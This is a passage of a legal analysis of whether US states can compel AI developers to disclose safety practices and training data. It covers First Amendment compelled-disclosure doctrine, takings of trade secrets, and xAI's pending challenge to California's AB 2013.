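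The state would easily win this case under the test of fact, and the developer would easily win it under the test of topic. Under the test of side-taking, the result depends mostly on how the duty is drafted. A duty to publish any rules the developer already has about its model's answers, on any subject, is close to the neutral duty that the Second Circuit approved in *Volokh*, because a developer without a rule on politics could say nothing about politics. A yes-or-no question about whether the developer has a policy on political bias is riskier, since the state has picked the subject, but it resembles the milder law that Smith suggested. A duty to define political bias and count the biased answers would repeat the part of AB 587 on which California lost.

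## What reason must the state give, and when is a disclosure duty too burdensome?

A company can win a First Amendment challenge to a disclosure duty even when the duty covers only a plain, uncontroversial fact about its product. Under *Zauderer*, the state needs an adequate reason for requiring the disclosure, the disclosure has to serve that reason, and the duty must not discourage the company from speaking. Intermediate scrutiny involves similar questions but holds the state to a higher standard.

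### Milk and consumer curiosity

In 1993 the Food and Drug Administration approved rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows give more milk. It found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, and it did not require labels. Vermont required them in a 1994 law, under which shops could mark the affected products with a blue dot and post a sign explaining the dot. The sign also included the FDA's finding.

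Dairy and grocery trade associations challenged the law in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* (1995). A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont let it stand, but recorded that Vermont did not claim to have passed it for health or safety reasons. The state relied on strong consumer interest and the public's "right to know."

That concession cost Vermont the case. In 1996 the Second Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It applied intermediate scrutiny and held that consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough interest to justify compelling even an accurate statement. Rosenbaum and Taylor (1996), in *Federal Appeals Court Finds State Food Labeling Law Unconstitutional*, quote the majority's worry that there would otherwise be "no end" to what states could make manufacturers disclose. Curious shoppers, the majority thought, could buy from companies that volunteered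 the information. (Rosenbaum had represented the dairy industry in the case.)

In his dissent in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy*, Judge Pierre Leval accused the majority of ignoring the evidence. Vermonters had told the legislature and pollsters that they worried about their own health, the health of cows, the survival of small farms and the manipulation of nature. Some of these worries had a firm basis, since the hormone's label warned of udder infections. Leval also argued that the health worries were real despite the FDA's approval. A federal audit had found that 102 of 198 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 had serious risks that emerged only after approval.

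Leval gave a better account of what Vermonters feared, but the majority could fairly reply that Vermont had not adopted those fears as its reasons for the law.

The Second Circuit later confined *Amestoy* to cases in which the state offers no reason except consumer curiosity. In 2001 it upheld another Vermont law, which required labels on lamps containing mercury, because the labels could keep mercury out of the environment. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule on calorie counts as a measure against obesity. When Vermont later required labels on genetically engineered food, the Vermont Public Interest Research Group argued in support that the case differed from *Amestoy* because Vermont had now set out its interests. A trial judge refused to suspend the law in 2015, and Congress preempted it before the Second Circuit could rule.

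Courts have accepted public health, safety, environmental protection and the prevention of deception as adequate reasons. *Stolfi* added that a state may try to make a market work better by strengthening the bargaining position of buyers who know much less than sellers. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit required a "substantial" interest but read that to mean only a more than trivial one. Consumer curiosity alone is not enough, but a state can easily satisfy that rule if it gives another purpose and doesn't disown it in court. A state that defended an AI disclosure law only by citing polls showing that people want to know more about AI would repeat Vermont's mistake.

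### A number that did no work

A good purpose does not justify a disclosure requirement that has no connection to it. California lost on this point over SB 976, its 2024 law on social media addiction. The law restricts the personalized feeds that companies may show to minors without a parent's consent. It also requires companies to publish each year how many minors use their service, how many have parental consent to see such a feed, and how many have the law's protective settings on or off.

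NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the duty to publish these figures. California had argued that *Zauderer* applied because the counts were factual. Davila concluded that they were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, the companies had no economic motive to publish them, and they described how users behave rather than how good the service is.

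The judge therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the disclosure duty failed because it made "no discernable contribution" to protecting minors. He saw no reason why publishing the number of teenagers on a platform would make teenagers use it less, or why publishing statistics on parental consent would lead parents to refuse consent.

No appeals court has reviewed that ruling. California did not appeal it, as Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) noted in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on other parts of SB 976. Davila ruled on the law again in August 2026, but his order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026) deals with personalized feeds and mentions the suspended duty only in a footnote. The pending Ninth Circuit appeal is also about the feeds, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

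The 2024 ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, reached eight months before *Stolfi*. A court following *Stolfi* might be more willing to treat the counts as commercial speech, perhaps because parents choosing a service would want to know how many children use it. The court could then apply the lenient test, but the connection between the counts and the harm would still be weak. Even the lenient test requires a disclosure to be "reasonably related" to the state's purpose, and a disclosure that does nothing for that purpose fails it.

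Davila may have defined the purpose too narrowly, though. Nelson described the figures as a way for California to learn how often parents opt out, which a legislature would need to know to judge whether its law works. But that purpose justifies reporting the figures to the Attorney General better than it justifies publishing them.

Oregon did better in *Stolfi* because it could say who would use the drug-price reports and how. If a state made AI developers publish the hours they spent testing each model for dangerous abilities, the number would be as factual as a count of teenagers, but a high figure might reflect thoroughness, a slow team or a worrying model. The state would need to explain what a customer or researcher could learn from it, and should do so in the statute. In the same 2024 order, Davila suspended a ban on night-time notifications partly because it covered Facebook but not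 the sports site ESPN. He conceded that a good explanation might exist, but refused to supply one for the state.

### How large can a warning be?

San Francisco required billboards and some other advertisements for sugary drinks to devote 20 percent of their space to a warning about obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), all eleven Ninth Circuit judges on the case agreed that the city should lose at the preliminary stage, though they gave different reasons.

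The majority ruled on the warning's size and did not decide whether its content was factual. Research cited by the city's own expert had tested warnings half as large, and the city could not show why it needed larger ones. The court followed *NIFLA*, in which a required notice would have drowned out a short advertisement. It did not say that a 10 percent warning would be lawful, or that every larger one would be unlawful.

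San Francisco, like Vermont, lost because of something in its own case. The ruling also shows that the state must justify each feature of a disclosure, including the type size, and not just the general idea.

AB 2013 and the frontier safety laws largely avoid this objection because developers publish the documents on their own websites. A law requiring a long warning above every chatbot answer would be harder to defend, because the state would need evidence that a shorter or less frequent warning would not be enough.

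### Explaining millions of decisions

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts in ways the states disliked. Both laws also imposed disclosure duties, some much larger than others.

The smaller disclosure duties in the Florida and Texas laws were general. Florida required platforms to publish their standards for removing posts and tell users when the rules changed. Texas required platforms to publish a use policy, explain how they select and rank content, and report moderation figures twice a year. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, both found that these general duties would probably survive *Zauderer* review.

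The courts parted over the duty to explain individual decisions:

| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must get | A "thorough rationale," and an account of how the platform learned of the post | The reason for the removal, and a right to appeal |
| Deadline | Seven days | Notice at the time of removal; 14 days to decide an appeal |
| Financial exposure | Up to $100,000 in damages per claim | Court orders, but no damages |
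| Appeals court's view | Probably invalid | Probably valid |

The Eleventh Circuit thought that having to explain millions of decisions a day was unduly burdensome and would discourage platforms from moderating at all. It also considered the penalties, because a platform could owe millions of dollars if its explanations were not "thorough" enough, a vague term, in the view of a later court.

The Fifth Circuit was not persuaded by the volume, reasoning that platforms already ran a complaint process for much of their content and only had to "scale up." It also held that a burden matters under *Zauderer* only if it discourages protected speech, so effort and expense alone are not enough.

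The outcomes of the Florida and Texas cases are compatible, even if their reasoning isn't. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) argued in a Supreme Court brief that Florida's explanation duty was unconstitutional and Texas's was valid. That position is sensible because the two laws differ in wording and remedies.

### What *Moody* settled, and what it left open

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both decisions without choosing between them. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, and Justice Elena Kagan explained that the lower courts had not compared the laws' constitutional and unconstitutional applications, as such challenges require. The arguments had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and nobody had worked out what the laws meant for Gmail, Etsy, Venmo or Uber.

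Most of Kagan's opinion concerns platforms' editorial judgment. She wrote only one thing about the explanation duties, that lower courts must ask whether the disclosure unduly burdens expression for each service covered. She did not say how much burden is too much or whether expense counts. The Court had not agreed to hear questions about the general disclosures.

Just Security, a law and policy website, took the opinion as a sign that courts should defer to lawmakers who require factual disclosures, but a few citations of *Zauderer* are weak support for that reading. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that NetChoice had not contested *Zauderer* in the Eleventh Circuit, and he wants the Court to reconsider the test.

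Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, discussed the burden at more length. NetChoice had identified only one large group of affected decisions, the billions of comments that YouTube removes each year. Alito did not see why disclosing the basis for removal would discourage YouTube from speaking if software removes the comments. He also noted that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires similar explanations, "yet the sky has not fallen," and suggested that the lower courts examine whether compliance had chilled speech in Europe. His opinion is not binding, but states can use it to decide what evidence to collect.

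*Moody* makes burden a poor ground for a facial challenge, because cost and volume vary widely among companies. Challengers do better when a law raises the same problem for everyone. In the SB 976 appeal, Nelson rejected a facial attack on the feed rules because NetChoice had not shown how the many different feeds work. But he accepted one against a rule hiding the number of "likes" from minors, because that rule applied in the same way to every site. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), objects that he never asked what other kinds of feedback the rule covered. It warns that legislatures may now draft vaguely to make facial challenges harder. That criticism seems right, but for now the distinction favors developers who challenge what a state asks over those who challenge the burden of answering.

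### What would burden an AI developer?

The expense of compliance alone is unlikely to make a disclosure duty too burdensome. A large developer under SB 53 probably publishes system cards already, so the Fifth Circuit's "scale up" answer fits it well. The two-person startup under AB 2013 has a more sympathetic complaint, because paperwork that is minor for a large company might delay its product. It would still have to show that the burden suppresses speech, and people dispute whether releasing a model is speech.

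Alito's point about Europe applies here too. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A developer that has complied without cutting back on what it says would struggle to prove that a similar duty in California reduces its speech. The developer could answer that it complied under threat of fines, in a legal system without the First Amendment.

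Existing laws require documents for each model, year, quarter or incident, so the number of disclosures is not much of a problem. It would become one if a state required developers to explain every chatbot refusal. A service that handles 100 million requests a day and declines one in a hundred would have to provide a million explanations daily. The chatbot could write them at little cost, but a model's explanation does not always match what caused its behavior. The developer would be responsible for a million statements a day that no employee had checked, and the easiest way to reduce that risk would be to refuse less often. If courts treat refusals as the developer's own expression, this pressure to refuse less is the kind of chilling effect the Eleventh Circuit feared.

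Developers may also respond to a reporting duty by running fewer tests, so that they have less to report. This could defeat the purpose of a safety law, but it is weak evidence of a First Amendment burden because running a test is mostly conduct rather than speech. Stronger evidence would be that a developer had stopped publishing voluntary research, or cut detail from it, because regulators might compare every sentence with its mandatory reports.

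Courts differ on whether penalties count as part of the burden. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, a heavy fine tied to a vague word does count, so New York's requirement that large developers describe their safety measures "in detail" could be challenged on that ground. But a developer writes one framework rather than a huge number of explanations, and only the Attorney General can sue. AB 2013's requirement of a "high-level summary" is just as vague but less threatening, because it calls for a short answer, while a short answer could be penalized under a requirement to be "thorough."

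Penalties for inaccuracy are easier to defend, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But they could also punish honest mistakes about uncertain risks, which would give a careful company a reason to write as little as possible. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it reduces this danger by exempting statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

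## When is forced disclosure of a trade secret an unconstitutional taking?

A company that objects to helping its rivals can claim that a disclosure law takes its trade secrets. It has to show that the information is its property, that the law takes that property rather than merely regulating it, and that the state has not paid for it.

The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the taking of trade secrets, and it concerned pesticides. Two appeals courts have since applied that decision, one to cigarettes and the other to medicines, and reached opposite results.

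### What a trade secret is, and how publication destroys it

Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and Congress used a similar definition in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The information must be valuable because it is secret, it must be reasonably well guarded, and competitors must not be able to readily find it out by proper means. New York instead follows an older definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law. That definition covers any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it.

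A compilation can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public. An AI developer's list of forty public websites might qualify if choosing them took work and its rivals don't know which sites are on the list.

Trade secret law protects the owner against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a competitor who discovers the secret independently or by taking the product apart. It also doesn't necessarily override a state's disclosure law. In the Oregon drug-pricing case, PhRMA argued that the Defend Trade Secrets Act preempted the reporting duty, but the trial judge ruled for the state on that claim, according to Koh.

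The Constitution does not create property, so a court looks to state law to decide whether a company owns its secret. This question is usually easy to answer. Oregon's tax code, for example, lists trade secrets as intangible personal property.

Forced publication damages a trade secret more than most regulation damages land. A company that must publish a formula can still use it but loses the power to stop others from using it, which was its entire property right. A farmer who must let hikers cross a field still owns the field and can keep everyone else out.

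### Monsanto's data in three periods

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government's use and disclosure of a company's pesticide test data was a taking. Manufacturers had to register a pesticide before selling it in the United States, which required giving the government test data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. A 1978 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consult one company's data when reviewing a competitor's application, and to disclose most of the data to the public. A trial judge found that both uses would take Monsanto's property and blocked them.

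Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, agreed that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. To decide whether the EPA would take that property, he turned to *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court had let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Under *Penn Central*, courts consider three factors:

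- the economic impact of the regulation on the owner;
- how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically invades the property or adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good.

Blackmun thought Monsanto's expectations were so important in this case that he didn't need to consider anything else. Those expectations depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each batch of data, and Congress had changed the law twice.

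| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide statute did not address disclosure of health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose data that it agreed were secret | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
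| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health, safety and environmental data, secret or not | No |

Monsanto could claim a taking only for data it had submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality. After 1978, it knew the terms and submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell its products. Blackmun wrote that such a voluntary exchange "can hardly be called a taking" as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could keep a pesticide's data secret by selling that pesticide only abroad.

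The result for the oldest data is the hardest to defend. Before 1972, a general criminal statute punished federal employees who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. Blackmun replied that the statute was not a promise to Monsanto. He added that a company in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have realized that the government might one day decide to disclose its data.

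Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. The government's policy had been to keep the data confidential, and she considered a criminal penalty for disclosure at least as reassuring as the 1972 promise, which mostly carried no penalty. She found it strange that a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise only if Congress had put it in the pesticide laws. She was probably right about what Monsanto had expected. But no other justice joined her, so a company that gives the government a secret needs an explicit promise of confidentiality and shouldn't rely on the government's past practice.

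### Syrup and "fair information"

Blackmun also cited *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the source of an older rule that a state may make disclosure a condition of sale. A company that sold a syrup called Mary Jane argued that a Kansas law took its secret formula by requiring labels to list ingredients in order of quantity. The Supreme Court answered that no manufacturer has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information" about them, and that the right to keep a recipe secret is subject to the state's power to require that information.

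States often quote that passage, but the facts of the case make it weaker support for them. As Judge Juan Torruella pointed out in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), Mary Jane's label already listed the ingredients in order of quantity, so there was no secret left to protect. The original dispute was about the label's failure to call the syrup a compound and to say where the company made it.

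Torruella also doubted that "fair information" means the whole recipe. Federal food law lets manufacturers write "spices" or "flavoring" without naming each one, which keeps many recipes secret. On his reading, *Corn Products* supports a state that requires a summary of a product's ingredients much more than one that requires a full list.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report every added ingredient in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state's health department would publish the information if there was a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking.

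Only a few people inside each cigarette company knew the full formula for any brand, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Companies had tried to copy each other's cigarettes by chemical analysis and failed. They said an ordered list of ingredients would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts didn't dispute this.

A divided panel of the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, upheld the law in 2001. The court then withdrew that decision and reheard the case en banc. Three judges took part, and each wrote a separate opinion:

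| | Torruella (lead opinion) | Selya (agreed with the result) | Lipez (dissent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | All three *Penn Central* factors | A reasonable expectation of secrecy is enough | All three *Penn Central* factors |
| Would publishing a full list be a taking? | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Is the law invalid on its face? | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies therefore won by two votes to one, but a different pair of judges agreed on the test, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) pointed out. A lawyer who cites *Reilly* to argue that ingredient lists are safe from disclosure has to explain which judges' reasoning is binding.

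Torruella found that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, and no other government published complete ingredient lists for each brand. Texas collected the lists but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain substances, such as ammonia or lead. The companies had accepted both laws. As for the economic impact, some of the brands were worth billions of dollars.

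He thought these two factors might not have been enough alone. The character of the law decided the case for him, because the law completely destroyed the secrets in return for a speculative benefit. He wrote that a state should have to show more than that disclosure "could" help before it destroys trade secrets this way. He also doubted that full lists would inform smokers well, since a dangerous additive might appear in the middle of a long list of harmless ones.

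Massachusetts argued that the companies could keep their secrets by leaving the state, much as Monsanto could have sold abroad. Torruella replied that Monsanto had received valuable benefits for its data, including a registration and, for new active ingredients, a period of exclusive use, while the tobacco companies would receive only permission to keep selling a legal product. He concluded that a state can't require companies to give up a constitutional right in exchange for that permission.

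Judge Bruce Selya thought the balancing was unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that if a company reasonably expects its secret to stay secret, disclosure is a taking, however good the state's reasons are. Torruella objected that this would threaten many existing statutes, including one that lets the EPA disclose confidential data about chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk to health. Selya answered that companies submitting data under such a statute already know it might be disclosed.

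Judge Kermit Lipez, dissenting, accepted most of Torruella's reasoning but not his conclusion. He argued that Massachusetts might publish only the harmful ingredients in a brand, which would serve public health without revealing the recipe. The companies could challenge a broader disclosure if the state proposed one. State regulations gave them 60 days' notice and kept the information confidential if they sued within that time.

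Lipez had the better argument about facial challenges, because the statute did not require publication of whole lists. Torruella answered that a company couldn't safely wait to sue. Under *Monsanto*, a company that submits a secret without a promise of confidentiality may lose its claim by submitting it.

### Drug prices in Oregon

Oregon's drug-pricing law is somewhat like the Massachusetts law, because the state may publish a reported trade secret if it decides the public interest requires it. PhRMA claimed that every use of this exception would be a taking.

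Oregon had never used the exception, although drug makers' claims of secrecy had grown from 4,865 in May 2020 to more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon argued that PhRMA had therefore suffered no injury and had sued too early. Koh disagreed, partly because Oregon had not promised to leave the exception unused. The state's lawyer, when asked, had said it was "possible" that the lawsuit had influenced Oregon's restraint so far.

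Judge Mosman had found that all three *Penn Central* factors favored PhRMA, but Koh found that none did. Much of the difference arose because PhRMA brought a facial challenge, which would fail if even one disclosure under the exception might not be a taking.

On expectations, Koh reasoned that manufacturers should have known more disclosure might come, because Congress had regulated drug labels since 1906 and several states had recently passed laws on drug-price transparency. Oregon's trade secret law had allowed public-interest disclosures since the state adopted the uniform act in 1987. PhRMA's members were in the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because they submitted their secrets under a statute that openly authorized disclosure and could avoid the risk by not selling in Oregon.

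On economic impact, she accepted that publication can destroy a secret that consists of one number. But many trade secrets are compilations, and a company might keep most of a compilation's value if the state published only part of it. This resembles Lipez's argument about harmful ingredients.

In assessing the character of the government's action, Koh treated the law as an ordinary adjustment of economic benefits and burdens. Oregon could publish a secret only after deciding that the public interest required it, and in some cases that interest might clearly outweigh the company's. A law that makes companies publish automatically, without an official weighing those interests, would not have this advantage.

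Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed, but for a narrower reason. He reasoned that Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy there, and he did not rely on how heavily governments regulate medicines. A state whose trade secret law has no similar exception would get less help from his opinion than from Koh's.

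### How much does a "highly regulated" industry lose?

Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, drug makers can still bring a takings claim over a particular disclosure of their trade secrets. Koh wrote that expectations vary with the kind of secret and the public interest at stake, and she rejected only the claim that every disclosure would be a taking. PhRMA overstated the ruling when it told the Supreme Court that drug makers can never bring such claims because they chose a highly regulated market. But a suit would be difficult, because Koh's comparison with Monsanto's position after 1978 applies to anyone who submits information under a law that authorizes publication.

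PhRMA also argued that the ruling conflicts with *Reilly*. The two do conflict over whether permission to sell a lawful product counts as a benefit that a state can exchange for trade secrets, but they conflict less over how much an industry's regulation matters. Torruella began his opinion in *Reilly* by calling tobacco heavily regulated, and the companies still won, but the First Circuit has since given regulation more weight. The controlling opinion in a 2005 case on pharmacy benefit managers, who negotiate drug prices for insurers, said that companies in a heavily regulated field should have expected possible disclosure, and Koh cited that opinion.

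*Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) says the case raises broader questions about how far states can compel the disclosure of trade secrets across regulated sectors.

An AI developer can argue that its industry is nothing like pharmaceuticals. California passed its training-data law in 2024, more than a century after Congress began regulating drug labels, and developers don't need anything like a pesticide registration before releasing a model. A state could reply that Blackmun mentioned public concern as well as regulation, and that there is plenty of public concern about AI. It could also point out that Koh relied on a wider principle, that owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should always be aware that a new regulation might make it worthless. Applied literally, that principle would nearly eliminate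 the expectations factor for any business.

A product's danger may be a better dividing line than the amount of regulation. In a later case about raisins, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about letting companies sell hazardous substances on the condition that they disclose information about the hazards. A state could rely on that description to require a developer to disclose what it knows about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but would have more trouble using it to justify requiring a list of the novels in a training set.

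### Raisins, union organizers and the argument for a per se taking

*Penn Central* gives judges a lot of discretion, so companies would prefer a rule that automatically treats some disclosures as takings. The government must pay for these "per se takings" even if it has an excellent reason and the owner loses little.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to personal property. It found a taking where a federal program to stabilize raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The government argued that growers accepted this in return for being allowed to sell the rest, as Monsanto had accepted disclosure. The Court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit the government can "hold hostage" until the owner gives up a constitutional right.

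In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed a California rule that let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that the rule was a per se taking, even though the access was intermittent, because it took away the growers' right to exclude people.

Together, *Horne* and *Cedar Point* suggest an argument that forced disclosure of a trade secret is a per se taking. *Horne* shows that the per se rule isn't limited to land, and *Cedar Point* shows that the government can take property by taking the right to exclude. A trade secret consists of little besides that right. If requiring a farm to admit organizers for a few hours is a taking, requiring a company to make a formula permanently public would seem to be one too.

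Selya had made much the same argument in *Reilly*, well before either decision. He observed that ten undeveloped acres in Manhattan are worth more than ten similar acres in rural Maine because more people want access to them and the owner can refuse it. A trade secret gets its value in the same way, so he saw no principled reason to protect land with a firm rule and trade secrets with a balancing test.

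The main obstacle to treating forced disclosure as a per se taking is *Monsanto*. Justice Blackmun recognized that disclosure destroys a trade secret and still applied *Penn Central*. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished *Monsanto* but did not overrule it. In *Cedar Point*, it cited *Monsanto* in explaining that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. Lower courts have to follow *Monsanto* until the justices say otherwise.

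In a related argument, PhRMA relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) rather than claiming a physical taking like the one in *Horne*. Under *Lucas*, a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is automatically a taking. Koh doubted that this rule covers intangible property, noting that the Court in *Lucas* had contrasted land with personal property. She also pointed out that a partial disclosure might leave some of a secret's value intact.

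Information also differs from raisins in that a company can still use its data after publishing it, while a grower who gives up a ton of raisins no longer has them. Blackmun said this doesn't change the economic impact, because the secret's value lay in having it alone. It may still be a reason not to call publication a physical seizure. If courts did, the state could owe compensation for ingredient labels and many other ordinary disclosures whenever a company had kept the information secret, no matter how useful the disclosure was.

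The per se argument is therefore weak before a trial judge. A developer might include it in a complaint mainly to preserve it for a later appeal, because it is a serious argument before the Supreme Court.

### Compensation, declarations and injunctions

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA from using the data, because the government may pay for a taking afterwards. Monsanto could instead sue the federal government for compensation and might have a claim for some of its data, but it had no way to keep any of the data secret.

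The same principle generally applies to states. A company usually can't make a state pay damages in federal court, because states have immunity there, but it can normally seek compensation in the state's own courts. As long as it can, a federal judge has little reason to stop the disclosure. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to bring takings claims against local governments in federal court, but said that injunctions are still generally unavailable when the owner can get adequate compensation.

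A company can get an injunction if no compensation is available, the taking lacks legal authority, or the taking is not for a public use. The public-use requirement is easy to meet. Blackmun found it satisfied even when the EPA used Monsanto's data to help its competitors, because quicker registration could bring cheaper products to market. He added that publishing safety data lets people check the agency's decisions and judge their own risks.

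*Reilly* is not a very good model for developers who want to stay silent, even though the tobacco companies won an injunction. Torruella acknowledged in a footnote that an injunction is not normally available for a taking. This one stood only because Massachusetts had failed to object to it on appeal, and another state's lawyers are unlikely to make the same mistake.

The companies also argued that the regulations violated due process because they would lose their secrets before getting a proper hearing. Torruella did not decide that claim, and Lipez rejected it because the regulations gave companies notice and a chance to sue. The claim might succeed against a state that published secrets without warning. But due process would entitle the company to a hearing, and the state could still publish the secrets if it won.

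PhRMA gave up its request for an injunction and instead sought a declaration that Oregon would violate the Constitution whenever it used the public-interest exception without paying compensation at the same time. Koh thought PhRMA had standing to seek the declaration because it would bind Oregon in later suits for compensation, but she rejected the request on the merits.

A declaration leaves publication legal but can make it expensive. If the average claimed secret in Oregon were worth $100,000, publishing all 10,500 could cost the state over $1 billion, and an agency facing that bill would probably publish very little. The prospect of paying is less of a deterrent when a statute makes the company itself publish, as AB 2013 does, because no official decides for each secret whether disclosure is worth the cost. To stop those disclosures, the legislature would have to change the law, or a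 court would have to block it on some other ground.

To receive compensation, a developer would also have to prove what the secret was worth before publication and how much of that value publication destroyed, which may be difficult if it has never sold or licensed the information. A company that mainly wants to avoid disclosure therefore still needs a First Amendment claim. xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 includes both takings and First Amendment claims.

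### A 2022 model and a 2026 model

Suppose a developer spends $3 million in 2022 testing combinations of data sources and trains a model on the best one. In 2024 its state passes a law that, starting in 2026, will require every developer with a model on the market to post the model's data sources and their rough proportions. In 2026 the developer trains a new model on a better combination. It has kept both combinations secret and sues before posting either.

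The developer has a better claim of reasonable expectations for the 2022 combination because, when it did the work, state law protected trade secrets and no statute required it to disclose this one. The developer has given its list to nobody, which weakens any comparison the state might draw with Monsanto before 1972. The law did not address disclosure then, but Monsanto had already given its data to the government without a promise of confidentiality. Judges Torruella and Selya both thought that difference mattered.

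By 2026, however, the old list may not be worth much. Competitors may have found better combinations, so a rival might pay only $50,000 for it. The developer can't recover the $3 million merely because it spent that amount. It might also be able to keep the list secret by withdrawing the old model before the duty begins, though it would lose whatever the model still earned.

The new combination could be worth far more, say $10 million, but the developer created it two years after the legislature announced the rule. In the Ninth Circuit, the state would rely on *Stolfi* and argue that the developer knew it would have to disclose if it sold its model, and chose to sell. The developer would answer that AI was not a highly regulated industry and that the state gave it nothing in return. It could add that *Stolfi* rejected only a claim about every disclosure, while its own claim concerns one list.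 It would probably still lose on the expectations factor.

The developer's claim would have a better chance in the First Circuit. Torruella relied on *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that a landowner can challenge a regulation that was already in force when he acquired the land. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause" by waiting for property to change hands. On that view, the 2024 law counts against the developer but doesn't automatically defeat its claim.

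A trade secret can be older than the model that uses it, so the model's training year is not always the right date to use. If the 2026 model still draws on a valuable source that the developer discovered in 2022, that part of the list is a secret dating from 2022. The developer should separate it from the rest and prove when it found the source, what it did to keep the source secret and what the source is still worth.

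The developer's claim would also be much stronger if the state promised secrecy and then broke that promise. Suppose the 2024 law had required developers to send their lists to an agency and had forbidden the agency to disclose trade secrets. The developer files its list in 2026, and in 2027 the legislature orders the agency to publish everything it holds. This is close to what happened with the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the developer would have a good claim for the value of its list. The agency could probably still publish the list while a court decided how much the state owed.

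## Can a state make developers publish a summary of their training data?

So far, a state can. xAI asked a federal judge to suspend AB 2013, the California law that requires these summaries, and the judge refused on March 4, 2026. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no decision as of November 28. The trial judge has paused his own proceedings until the appeal ends, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

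### A lawsuit and a posting

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty took effect. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* puts the complaint at 55 pages and quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The next day, the company published a short summary of its training data anyway, in a document titled *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains in a footnote that this was a precaution, that the summary reveals no trade secrets, and that California might find it insufficient.

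xAI was therefore suing less over what it had published than over what the state might demand next. California argued that the company had no standing, meaning no concrete injury that entitled it to sue. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California disagreed. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives his reasons: xAI had complied only in part, it wanted to disclose no more, and the state would not rule out enforcement.

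After a hearing on February 23, Bernal asked the state for a further filing. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports xAI's complaint that the state, in its response, still had not properly said whether it planned any enforcement action. California could have removed much of the dispute by accepting xAI's posting as sufficient, but every other developer could then have published just as little.

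### Did xAI show that it had a secret?

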